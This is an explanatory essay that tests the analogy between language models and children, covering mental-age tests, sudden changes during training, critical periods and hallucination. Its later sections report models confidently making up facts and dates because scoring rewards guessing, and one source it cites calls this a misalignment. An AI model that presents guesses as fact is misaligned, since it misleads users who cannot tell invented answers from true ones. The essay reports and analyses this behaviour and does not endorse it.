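Other tests have led to very different ages for the same models. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *CogLM*, wrote 1,220 multiple-choice questions about ten abilities from Piaget's four stages. They gave a sample of the questions to people aged 6 to 20 and used 141 of the completed questionnaires to develop and check a formula that turns scores into an age:

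age = w₁ × stage 1 score + w₂ × stage 2 score + w₃ × stage 3 score + w₄ × stage 4 score + a constant

The weights (w₁ to w₄) are in the ratio 1 : 2.6 : 1.4 : 2.5. The formula gives GPT-3.5-turbo a mental age of 16 and GPT-4 one of 20, whereas Kosinski had placed GPT-3.5-turbo below three-year-olds and GPT-4 level with six-year-olds.

The formula adds the scores together, so a good score in one area can make up for a bad one in another. On planning, where 0 means guessing and 100 means no mistakes, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 7, GPT-4 scored 59 and adults scored 96. In one planning question, the model has to put four activities in an order that obeys three simple rules. It would be very odd for a 16-year-old to do no better than guess at this. The formula came from people whose abilities had developed together, so it gave an age of 16 to a model that had only some of a 16-year-old's abilities.

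Scores also depend on the format of the questions. GPT-4 scored 96 on object permanence in CogLM, which asks in words whether a ball is still there under a cloth, but the later GPT-4o was right on little more than half of CoreCognition's picture and video questions on the same concept. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2022 and 2023, so the mental ages they assigned don't apply to today's models.

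*Profiles of Mind* (2026) compares ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek with people on tests of cognitive development. All four scored perfectly on language. ChatGPT and Gemini did better than university students at mathematics and causal reasoning, but all four did poorly on visual-spatial tasks. Averaging these results would give a mental age that fits neither the language nor the spatial scores.

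Small differences between two versions of a puzzle can have a similar effect. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) tested 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four models on letter puzzles, such as what "g h" should change to if "a b" changes to "a c". (Most people say "g i".) The study then repeated the puzzles with Greek letters and with an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols, listed in order so that nobody had to know it already. With ordinary letters, the children got 62% right and GPT-4o got 85%. With symbols, the children got 67%, while GPT-4o fell to 48% and Google's Gemma 2 to 14%.

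All four models dated from 2024, though the University of Amsterdam called them "today's leading AI models" when it announced these results in December 2025. Step-by-step reasoning models had become common in between. The study is good evidence that those four models relied on familiar alphabets more than children do, but it can't show that children would still outperform newer models.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, asked people and models to solve everyday problems without the usual tool. For example, to hold a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve, they could choose a coffee lid, which goes with coffee but doesn't help; a plant pot, which would work; or a succulent. Children aged 3 to 7 chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 96%. GPT-3.5-turbo, davinci-003, an early Claude and two open models did much worse, although they were nearly as good as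 people at saying which objects go together. Yiu and colleagues concluded that language models are good at passing on what people have already written, but that finding a new use for an object may require experience of the world.

The Berkeley group later reported 76% for GPT-4. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, point out that the gap between GPT-4 and the children was smaller than the gap between the children and the adults, yet nobody had concluded that children can't innovate. They wrote 20 harder questions of the same kind and gave them to 100 adults and to GPT-4o, but not to any children. When they asked GPT-4o to consider each object in turn before choosing, it got 85% right, almost the same as the adults. Their result makes it less likely that a system needs hands-on experience to choose an unusual tool, at least when someone describes the options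 in words.

| Model | Test | Result compared with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | False-belief stories (Kosinski) | Below age 3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | CogLM | Age 16 |
| GPT-4 | False-belief stories (Kosinski) | Age 6 |
| GPT-4 | CogLM | Age 20 |
| GPT-4o | Puzzles with ordinary letters | Better than ages 7 to 9 |
| GPT-4o | The same puzzles with symbols | Worse than ages 7 to 9 |
| GPT-4o | Choosing a substitute tool, with step-by-step prompt | Level with adults |

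### Why a score predicts more about a child

Schoolchildren with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more time to learn to read. You could make a fair guess at a pupil's reading ability from shoe size alone, but the same guess about an adult would be almost worthless.

Statisticians express this with the correlation between two measurements, r. If both scores are measured in standard deviations (a standard unit of spread) above or below the group's average, then the best straight-line prediction is:

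expected score on test B = r × score on test A

Suppose that among children aged 3 to 8, scores on a false-belief test and a planning test have a correlation of 0.7. A child who scores one standard deviation above average on the first test will, on average, score 0.7 standard deviations above average on the second. But that correlation describes the children tested. Among language models it might be 0.2 or even negative, and we can't work out which from a model's false-belief score.

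Children's abilities develop together because they depend on the same maturing brain, and because most children spend their early years in similar ways, talking, looking at things and handling them. In models, which abilities appear together depends on the training data and on what the developers rewarded. Even among people, Rivière and colleagues cite studies in which the false-belief test predicted other measures of social understanding only to a limited extent.

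This also answers Kosinski's argument that if models pass tests of theory of mind, then either they have it or the tests don't measure it in people. Ullman replied that a test can be valid for children and not for machines. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an experimenter secretly puts a red dot on a child's forehead and watches whether the child touches it when she sees her reflection. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot would pass without recognising itself, but the test would still be useful for children.

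Researchers could instead measure how scores on different tasks correlate across models. Kosinski found a correlation of 0.98 between his two kinds of story across the eleven models, but most of the models solved no tasks of either kind, so the correlation depended on the few that did. Slater and colleagues compared each of their tasks with a version in which the model only had to answer questions about the characters' beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false-belief tasks were about one-eighth as high when it had to act. At that ratio, a model that passed 90% of the question versions would pass only about 53% of the action versions. GPT-5 did about equally well on both. So a correlation measured on one model may not hold for another.

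### Tests that are unfair to the machine

A low score can also mislead. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone can do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A child may know an answer but be too shy to give it. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines often ignore this distinction, and that a fair comparison may require testing both under the same limitations. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two forms of what they call anthropocentric bias. One is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability, without checking whether something else caused the failure. The other is to deny that a model has an ability just because it does the task differently from a person.

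The first kind of bias could easily have affected several of these studies. In the letter puzzles, Stevenson and colleagues limited each reply to ten tokens, which left the models no room to work anything out. In the game about working and shirking, GPT-4.1 earned far less than people when Sohail and colleagues asked only for its choice, but about as much as people when they asked it to predict the employer's move first. Its parameters hadn't changed, so the first result underestimated what it could do. GPT-4o's score at choosing tools also rose by about 12 percentage points when Gjerde and colleagues asked it to consider the options one by one.

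Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, asked models about stories in which someone accidentally says something hurtful. GPT-4 did badly and Llama 2 did better than people. Follow-up questions showed that GPT-4 had made the right inference but avoided committing to it, while Llama 2 may have tended to assume that characters don't know things. The original scores therefore understated GPT-4's ability and may have overstated Llama 2's, so mental ages based on them would have put the wrong model ahead.

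The second kind of bias is harder to settle. Hu and colleagues would like researchers to ask whether a model uses the same computations as a person, whereas Millière and Rathkopf hold that a different method can still amount to a real ability. For many purposes the method doesn't matter. Developers need to know if a model can reliably mislead people, however it does so. But they need some idea of its method to predict how it will do in untested situations. For example, a model that has memorised a multiplication table will give the same answers as one that can multiply, but only for products in the table.

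## Sudden changes during training and whether they are stages

A parent who says that a three-year-old's tantrums are just a stage expects them to stop when the stage ends. To expect the same of a model's failures, we would need evidence that models go through something like Piaget's stages. Most of a model's training shows no sign of them, and its loss, the average surprisal that training is meant to reduce, usually falls smoothly. But researchers who compared checkpoints closely have found points where a model changes abruptly.

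### Learning to continue a pattern

A language model processes text in layers. Most layers contain attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier in the text. Two heads in different layers can form a circuit that continues a pattern that appeared earlier. For example, if a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model reaches "Mrs" again, the circuit helps the model predict "Dursley".

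1. The first head has already added to each word a record of the word before it, so "Dursley" carries the information that it followed "Mrs".
2. The second head, called an induction head, searches for a word that followed "Mrs", finds "Dursley", and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

The circuit works for any name, even one the model has never processed. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied 34 models during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which for a large model is perhaps the first 1–2% of training. The loss fell faster for a while, leaving a visible bump in its curve. Such a bump is unusual because the loss averages over so many words that learning arithmetic, for example, would barely affect it.

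The models also became much better at using earlier text. Before the change, surprisal was less than 0.15 units lower at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. Afterwards, it was about 0.4 units lower. This means the probability given to the correct token was at most about 16% higher at the later position before the change, and about 50% higher afterwards.

Some predictions got worse. A model improved at completing "The Dursleys" in the opening of the first Harry Potter book but did worse on the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text. Children make a similar mistake when they learn to add "-ed" to verbs and start saying "goed" after months of saying "went".

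Olsson and colleagues also tested whether the circuit caused the improvement. One-layer models never form the circuit because it needs two steps. When the researchers altered the design so that a single head could do both steps, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models took away almost all of their ability to use earlier text. For large models, the evidence is only that the circuit formed at the same time as the improvement.

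*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a similar jump in a simpler task. A small network had to choose one of five labels, two of which appeared in its input. It first learned to pick one of those two at random, and then its accuracy suddenly rose to 99.99%.

The circuit's two parts have a natural order because the second head can't find anything until the first has recorded which word came before. This supports a narrow version of the order claim, but the order comes from the circuit's design and doesn't depend on anything about child development.

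### The onset of grammar

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found an abrupt change in how a model handles grammar. They trained BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, on books and Wikipedia. Between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps (a step is one adjustment of the parameters), the loss fell steeply. First, some attention heads began to link words that belong together grammatically, such as "girl" and "sings" in "the girl in the red boots sings". Soon afterwards, the model's score on the grammar test BLiMP began to climb. This happened at about the same point in runs that started from different random parameters.

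Testing for shared development requires interfering with training, so the researchers added a penalty whenever an attention head linked grammatical neighbours. Neither change then clearly appeared, and after 100,000 steps the model scored 67% on BLiMP, compared with 74% for a model trained without the penalty. Much of the model's grammar therefore depended on those links.

When Chen and colleagues applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps, the model ended up slightly better than one trained normally, though the advantage faded with longer training. When they applied it for much longer, the heads never made the sudden shift, even after the penalty ended, because the model had learned another strategy. Rewarding the links throughout training didn't raise the BLiMP score and made the loss worse.

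This experiment gives the best support for the idea of stages because it shows one development depending on an earlier one. But Piaget held that no child skips a stage, and the model that never made the shift still learned some grammar, since it scored above the 50% expected from guessing. We also know of nothing in a toddler that corresponds to the links between attention heads and words.

### Memorising first and generalising later

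In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 96, which wrap around like the hours on a clock. The number after 96 is 0, so 50 + 50 = 3. Division reverses multiplication, so 1 ÷ 2 = 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which counts as 1.

There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 division problems, excluding division by zero. The researchers trained the network on half of them and tested it on the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about how large the number was.

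| Training steps | Problems used in training | New problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | Nearly all correct | About as good as guessing |
| 100,000 | Nearly all correct | Barely better than guessing |
| Nearly 1,000,000 | Nearly all correct | Nearly all correct |

For most of this time, the network had memorised the answers but couldn't work out new ones. Then it learned to generalise, long after its training score had stopped improving. Power and colleagues called this grokking.

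Grokking depends heavily on the conditions of training, although the network seems to resemble a pupil who learns her times tables by heart and later sees how multiplication works. Power and colleagues found it mainly when the network had barely enough examples to generalise. With more examples, the network improved on old and new problems at about the same time. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attributed the delay to the overall magnitude of the network's parameters. They produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, even found it in linear regression, a statistical method of fitting a line to data, which bears little resemblance to a child's development.

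For one more complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y, the network had only memorised its training problems after 100,000 steps, even when the researchers trained it on 95% of the possible problems. It might have generalised with more training. An early test would have shown the same pattern as with division, perfect scores on old problems and failure on new ones. Nobody could have told from those scores whether the network would later generalise.

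### Whether larger models gain abilities suddenly

Each of these three changes happened while a single network was training. Researchers have also argued about sudden differences between models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, small versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, got almost no three-digit additions and subtractions right, but the 13-billion-parameter version did much better.

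One example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" shows why a failure shouldn't be assumed to be permanent. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its design or the way they had trained it was the cause. Google's PaLM, which was about three times as large, later did better than chance without the change GPT-3's developers had suggested.

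In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such jumps come from the scoring. Many tests give no credit for an answer that is partly right. If a task has several steps and every step must be correct, then roughly:

chance of a correct answer = (chance of getting each step right)^(number of steps)

This assumes that a mistake in one step doesn't make a mistake in another more likely, which is only approximately true. For a task with ten steps, the formula gives:

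| Accuracy on each step | Accuracy on the whole task |
| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

Accuracy on each step rises by the same amount from row to row, but accuracy on the whole task stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a 50-question test, a model in either of the first two rows would probably get none or one right, so it would seem unable to do the task.

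Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with GPT-3 and related models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also looked at emergent abilities others had listed from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

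Wei and colleagues had noted that strict scoring can hide gradual progress, and found that loss improved on six tasks while accuracy stayed near chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation because they couldn't use it to predict the model size at which accuracy would start to rise. Some thresholds don't depend on scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network needs a minimum number of layers to solve. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that smoother measures remove some jumps but not others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the question as contested.

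The changes in induction heads and grammar are harder to attribute to scoring, because they appear in the loss, which is a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports several continuous measures shifting at the same time during training. So some sudden changes are real, while many of the jumps between smaller and larger models are at least partly due to scoring.

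The arithmetic is more useful to a forecaster than the idea of a stage. A model that gets four steps in five right will get only 11% of ten-step tasks right, which makes it look like a beginner. The formula shows how much that score would rise if the model got better at each step, but whether it will get better depends on what its developers do next.

### Developmental interpretability

Most interpretability researchers study a finished model to work out how it computes its answers. Developmental interpretability studies how the model's internal mechanisms form, change and disappear during training. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares the first approach to anatomy and the second to embryology.

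In a 2023 analysis of grokking, which the review describes, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network gradually built a general method for solving the problems while it still had the memorised answers, and then got rid of them. Much of the change that looked sudden from outside had been going on for some time.

Another study in the review found that networks can lose abilities in this way too. Researchers trained small networks on artificial data that they could handle either by using examples in the input or by storing the answers in their parameters. The networks often first learned to use the examples. With much longer training, they switched to stored answers and could no longer use the more flexible method, even as their loss kept falling. By contrast, a child who understands that spreading out counters leaves their number unchanged doesn't normally lose that understanding through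 practice.

Kendiukhov hopes that developers will be able to watch for the beginnings of dangerous abilities, such as deception, and intervene during training. The most detailed analyses so far have used small models, and he calls scaling up these analyses perhaps the biggest obstacle.

He also sees "striking parallels" between models and children, but the evidence for them is weak. In one study, researchers asked language models to write as children of different ages. The language became more complex as the requested age increased, with a "growth spurt" between ages one and two. But the models had already been trained, so the study shows how well they can imitate children and nothing about how they learned.

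The review also divides training into babbling, syntax and meaning. Babies babble partly to practise making sounds, whereas an untrained model produces nonsense because its parameters are random.

A third parallel does involve training. Researchers found that early checkpoints resembled children's brain activity and later ones increasingly resembled adults'. This is more relevant, but a resemblance alone doesn't show a shared cause. Frank and colleagues think any match between their word-learning networks and children probably comes from the structure of the problem rather than from a similar way of solving it.

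### Critical periods

A critical period is a time early in life when experience has effects that are hard to reverse later. A child born with a cataract may never see well with that eye if surgeons remove the cataract too late. Kendiukhov writes that models also become less able to acquire new abilities as training goes on. His only source for this is a 1997 article about language development in people, published in an ear, nose and throat journal, but other researchers have tested the idea directly on networks.

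Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, imitated the effect of a cataract by blurring the small photographs on which they first trained a network to recognise objects. They then trained it on sharp photographs for another 160 passes through the data, as many as a normal network got. If the blur had lasted more than about 40 to 60 passes, the network ended up making up to three times as many errors as normal. A short period of blur did the most damage around the 30th pass, when the network was learning fastest, and almost none late in training. Researchers had seen a similar pattern in kittens after temporarily blocking their vision.

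The harm depended on the kind of disturbance. Turning the photographs upside down did no lasting harm, and replacing them with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network learned from the blurred photographs that there was no fine detail to use, but learned nothing about photographs from the noise. A network has no maturing brain, so they concluded that learning alone can produce a critical period.

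This is one of the better parallels with animal development, because changing the timing of the damage in experiments changed its effects. But it counts against the claim that models outgrow their failures, because plenty of further training with good data did not remove a failure the network had from early in training.

An experiment on language learning gave a different result. People who start a second language as adults usually learn it less well than those who start as children, but they seldom forget their first. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained models on English and either German or Finnish, with 600 million tokens of each language. They trained some models on both languages together, and others on English after training on the first language had finished.

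The models that started English late learned it at least as well as those trained on both languages from the beginning, even when the first phase was eight times as long. They also forgot almost all of their first language once training in it stopped. Adults who emigrate don't forget theirs like this, but young children can. A study of Korean children adopted in France found that they no longer recognised Korean, even though some had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

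Constantinescu and colleagues produced a more human pattern by penalising changes to the parameters that mattered most for the first language. The models kept more of that language and learned English less well. These models had a critical period only when the researchers built one in, which is evidence against the view that any successful learner must have one, but only weak evidence that the critical period in people comes from the maturing brain. The researchers think that earlier, much smaller networks may have lost flexibility because they had less spare capacity. Whether a network has a critical period therefore seems to depend on the network and on what it is learning.

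A newborn's vision is blurry and almost colourless, and it improves over the first months. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, imitated this by training networks on videos that gradually went from blurred to sharp and from grey to colour, with the frames in their natural order. These networks recognised objects more reliably when pictures were distorted. They also found that a network trained this way first and then in the ordinary way recognised objects and judged depth better than one with ordinary training alone.

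Unlike most attempts to copy the order of a child's experience, this one helped. Cai and colleagues removed their blur gradually and trained their networks on video, whereas the artificial cataract experiment used labelled photographs and a constant, heavy blur that ended abruptly, so the two results don't contradict each other. Some changes inside Cai and colleagues' networks also resembled the growth and loss of connections in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, though this too is only a resemblance.

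### What this means for a finished model

Training has an order, and some of the changes during it are sudden. But induction heads form in perhaps the first 2% of a large model's training, so a failure that users notice after release has usually persisted through that change and the rest of training. The model's parameters are normally fixed by then, so there is no reason to expect a later stage.

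If the checkpoints show that a failure was becoming rarer right up to the end of training, developers have some reason to train the model further. They also have to test what the model could already do, because further training can remove abilities, as it did when the models that had learned German were then trained on English.

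## Hallucination described as a problem of immaturity

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. They make up court cases, book titles and dates, and a reader who doesn't know the subject can't tell these from true answers. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

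*Raise a child, not a god*, a 2025 Manila Bulletin column, argues that AI models hallucinate because they skip a childhood stage of learning. The columnist recalls Turing's child machine and complains that companies instead build "adult" AIs, trained on vast amounts of text, and then "act shocked when they hallucinate, bluff, or break under pressure". Children learn by trying things, making mistakes and being guided. The columnist wants models to have a graded syllabus too, and wants people to "treat error as part of growth".

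Others have put a date on the improvement. In June 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a professor in Delhi that he expected the hallucination problem to be in a much better state within a year and a half or two years (Fortune, 2023). In April 2024, Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (2024) reported a bolder forecast. DeepSeek-V3 produced its three birthdays in May 2025, just after that one-year forecast expired and just before Altman's two years ended.

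Young children also bluff. In 1980 the psychologists Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve asked five- and seven-year-olds questions with no sensible answer, such as whether milk is bigger than water, and nearly all the children answered. Later researchers found that children do this mostly with yes-or-no questions and more readily say "I don't know" to open ones. Whether they admit ignorance therefore depends partly on what they think the adult wants. They get better at it as they learn to judge what they know and find out that other people mind being misled. The claim that models will outgrow hallucination depends on something in their development having the same effect.

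### Why guessing pays

Kalai of OpenAI and his colleagues trace hallucination to both phases of training. In pretraining, a model learns which text is probable. It can learn spelling well because the same patterns recur in many words, but nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's birthdays.

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) estimates how many errors such facts should cause. Suppose a butterfly collector catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once. By a standard statistical rule, the chance that her next butterfly is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, roughly 20% of the birthdays that could come up next are missing from it. A model whose probabilities match reality must allow for these missing birthdays, but it cannot match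 the dates to the people, so the dates it produces for them are nearly always wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model that has only been pretrained to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

More training text would not end these errors, because it would bring in more rare facts along with the common ones. A model can avoid them by saying that it doesn't know, and post-training could teach it to do that. Kalai and colleagues think models often guess instead because of how developers and outside testers mark the answers. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model, like a student sitting an exam marked this way, can gain points by guessing and loses none.

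If p is the chance that a guess is right and c is the penalty for a wrong answer, then:

expected score from guessing = p − (1 − p) × c

Declining to answer scores 0, so guessing pays whenever this number is positive.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from a guess with a 10% chance of being right | How sure a model must be before guessing pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +0.10 | Any chance at all |
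| ¼ point | −0.125 | More than 20% |
| 1 point | −0.80 | More than 50% |
| 9 points | −8.00 | More than 90% |

Two hypothetical models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. Model A declines to answer the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets four right. Under the usual scoring, B scores 64 and A scores 60, so a developer choosing by score would release B. If each error lost a point, A would still score 60, but B would score 28.

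Reinforcement learning can teach the same habit directly if the program rewards only correct answers. Suppose a model makes a group of 16 attempts at a question, declining eight times and guessing eight times, and each guess has a 10% chance of being right. In 57% of such groups, at least one guess is right, and the program adjusts the parameters towards that guess. It never adjusts them towards "I don't know", because that answer can't score above the group's average.

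Comparing a model to a student in an exam also likens it to a human, but this comparison rests on a cause that affects both, the way their answers are marked. Kalai and colleagues add that people learn to express uncertainty outside school, "in the school of hard knocks", which resembles the skipped childhood. The columnist also wants models to state their uncertainty and to be taught honesty as a core subject, and Kalai and colleagues would presumably agree. The two diagnoses differ on exams. The columnist would keep models in low-risk roles "until they pass real exams". If Kalai and colleagues are right, models learn to bluff partly from exams with the usual marking, and a longer syllabus leading up to the same exams would reinforce the bluffing.

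Their argument is theoretical. They prove that guessing raises a model's expected score under the usual marking, but they didn't train two identical models under different marking schemes, so they can't say how much of any model's hallucination comes from the marking. Commercial priorities may matter as well. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reported that AI companies could do more to limit hallucination but were putting speed and scale first.

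*Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), a page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, describes hallucination as both a limitation and a misalignment, meaning that the model does something other than what people want. A model asked for a legal brief produces text that sounds like a lawyer's brief, including citations, whether or not the cases exist. Greater ability may remove a limitation, but it gives less reason to expect that a model will lose a habit that training rewards. The same doubt applies to misconduct by AI agents.

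### When larger models did worse

If hallucination were a matter of immaturity, larger and later models should have become steadily more truthful. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans found that the largest models were generally the least truthful on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One question asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Many people say you get arthritis, but probably nothing happens. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. In one family, the 6-billion-parameter model was truthful about 17 percentage points less often than the 125-million-parameter model.

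Researchers call this inverse scaling, where performance gets worse as models grow. Lin and colleagues explained that larger models are better at predicting what people write, and people often write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. When the researchers changed the questions into trivia that involved no popular misconception, the larger models did better. Small models also benefited from giving vague replies, which counted as truthful because they asserted nothing false.

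The pattern did not last. In their paper on emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues reported that the largest version of DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, beat chance on the multiple-choice form of the test by more than 20 points, while the smaller versions did no better than chance. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA after pretraining, but much better after post-training.

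In 2024 Lexin Zhou and colleagues published a broader comparison in *Nature*, "Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable". They tested three families of models, OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM models, on tasks including sums, anagrams, and questions on geography and science. They sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant replies evade the question or state that the model can't answer it.

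The larger models, and those post-trained to follow instructions, gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, and they gave plausible wrong answers to many of the questions that earlier models had avoided. People asked to check the answers often accepted these errors as correct. Zhou and colleagues also found that the models still made mistakes on questions people consider easy, so users couldn't avoid errors by asking only easy questions.

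Some of the early models' avoidance did not reflect good judgment, since a model without post-training may continue the text with something irrelevant. Even so, people using these models between 2020 and 2023 would not have seen them grow out of bluffing. The models became more likely to answer while developers were training them to be helpful.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. It measures guessing separately from knowledge:

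hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is therefore the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Because it leaves out correct answers, a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of what the model says is false.

In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Of the 42 questions in every 100 that it missed, it would give a wrong answer to 11%, or about five, and would decline or only partly answer the other 37. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At that rate, Carbon would have given about 25 wrong answers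 per 100 questions.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

All of these models date from September to November 2026, yet the highest rate is about fifteen times the lowest. The age of the technology can't explain that difference, so it must come from something the developers did differently. The companies have not published enough about their training to show exactly what.

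Release order does not reliably predict hallucination rates either. Carbon came out about four weeks after Argon and answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 11%, compared with Argon's 4%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' overall index of ability, but it guessed more often. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed in about September 2026, on the previous version of the test, was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%.

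Google's models show that guessing can fall a long way without any gain in knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, had a hallucination rate of 88%. In September 2026, Argon had a rate of 15% on the same test, before its questions changed. Yet Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly, five percentage points fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). As children get older, they usually learn more facts and also get better at recognising what they don't know, but in these models the two have moved independently.

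The exact figures depend on the questions. Artificial Analysis revised the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy and correcting faulty ones. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4%, although the model was the same, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51% to 50%. Rates from before and after the revision aren't directly comparable, but the gap between the two models is large in both versions.

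A low rate isn't always what a user wants. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 on it and Argon 46. We can work out from its net score and rate that Opus gets about 65 questions in 100 right and 17 wrong. Argon gets 48 right and only two wrong. Someone preparing for a pub quiz might prefer Opus, while a nurse checking a dose would probably prefer a model that declines to answer rather than guessing.

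Kalai and colleagues asked for changes to the main tests that developers compete on, because they doubted that a few extra tests for hallucination would be enough. Some testers have begun to make such changes. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave hallucination a 5% weight in the new version of its overall index, and factual accuracy another 10%. If the index simply adds up these parts, cutting a model's hallucination rate from 59% to 11% would raise its total by about 2.4 points, a worthwhile gain when the leading models are only a few points apart. Artificial Analysis's version of a legal-work test is stricter and gives no credit for a document that contains a serious hallucination.

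### Failures that did fade

People who expected AI's early mistakes to disappear have often been right. In 2022, image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion regularly drew people with six or seven fingers. Hands are small in most photographs, they bend into many shapes and often hide some of their fingers, and captions rarely describe them. Version 5 of Midjourney, released in March 2023, drew hands much better, and malformed ones are now uncommon. Midjourney published little about what it had changed, but developers in general used larger networks, chose and captioned their training pictures more carefully, and tuned the systems on pictures that people preferred. Some researchers worked specifically on hands. *HandRefiner*, a 2023 paper by Wenquan Lu and colleagues, describes a program that fits a three-dimensional model of a hand, with the right number of fingers, over a badly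 drawn one and has the image generator redraw that part of the picture.

Mistakes in counting letters had a different cause. A language model receives text as tokens, not as individual letters. In 2024 many chatbots said that "strawberry" contains two r's. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in 2025 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other companies' models gave answers as high as 7. Developers largely solved this by training models to reason before they answer. Such a model can write out the word with each letter in its own token and then count the letters. A model that can run code can also count them with a one-line program. Models later used Python in a similar way to solve visual puzzles they had failed a few months earlier.

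Hallucination has also become less common in some systems. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92% on the earlier version of AA-Omniscience, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 51% and answered 4 percentage points more of the questions correctly. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (The Deep View, 2026) reports on a test by the AI company Oumi of the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results. Across 4,326 searches, the share of wrong answers fell from 15% when Google used Gemini 2 to 9% when it used Gemini 3. However, the newsletter also quoted a computer scientist, David Bader, who was more worried about how many people receive wrong answers.

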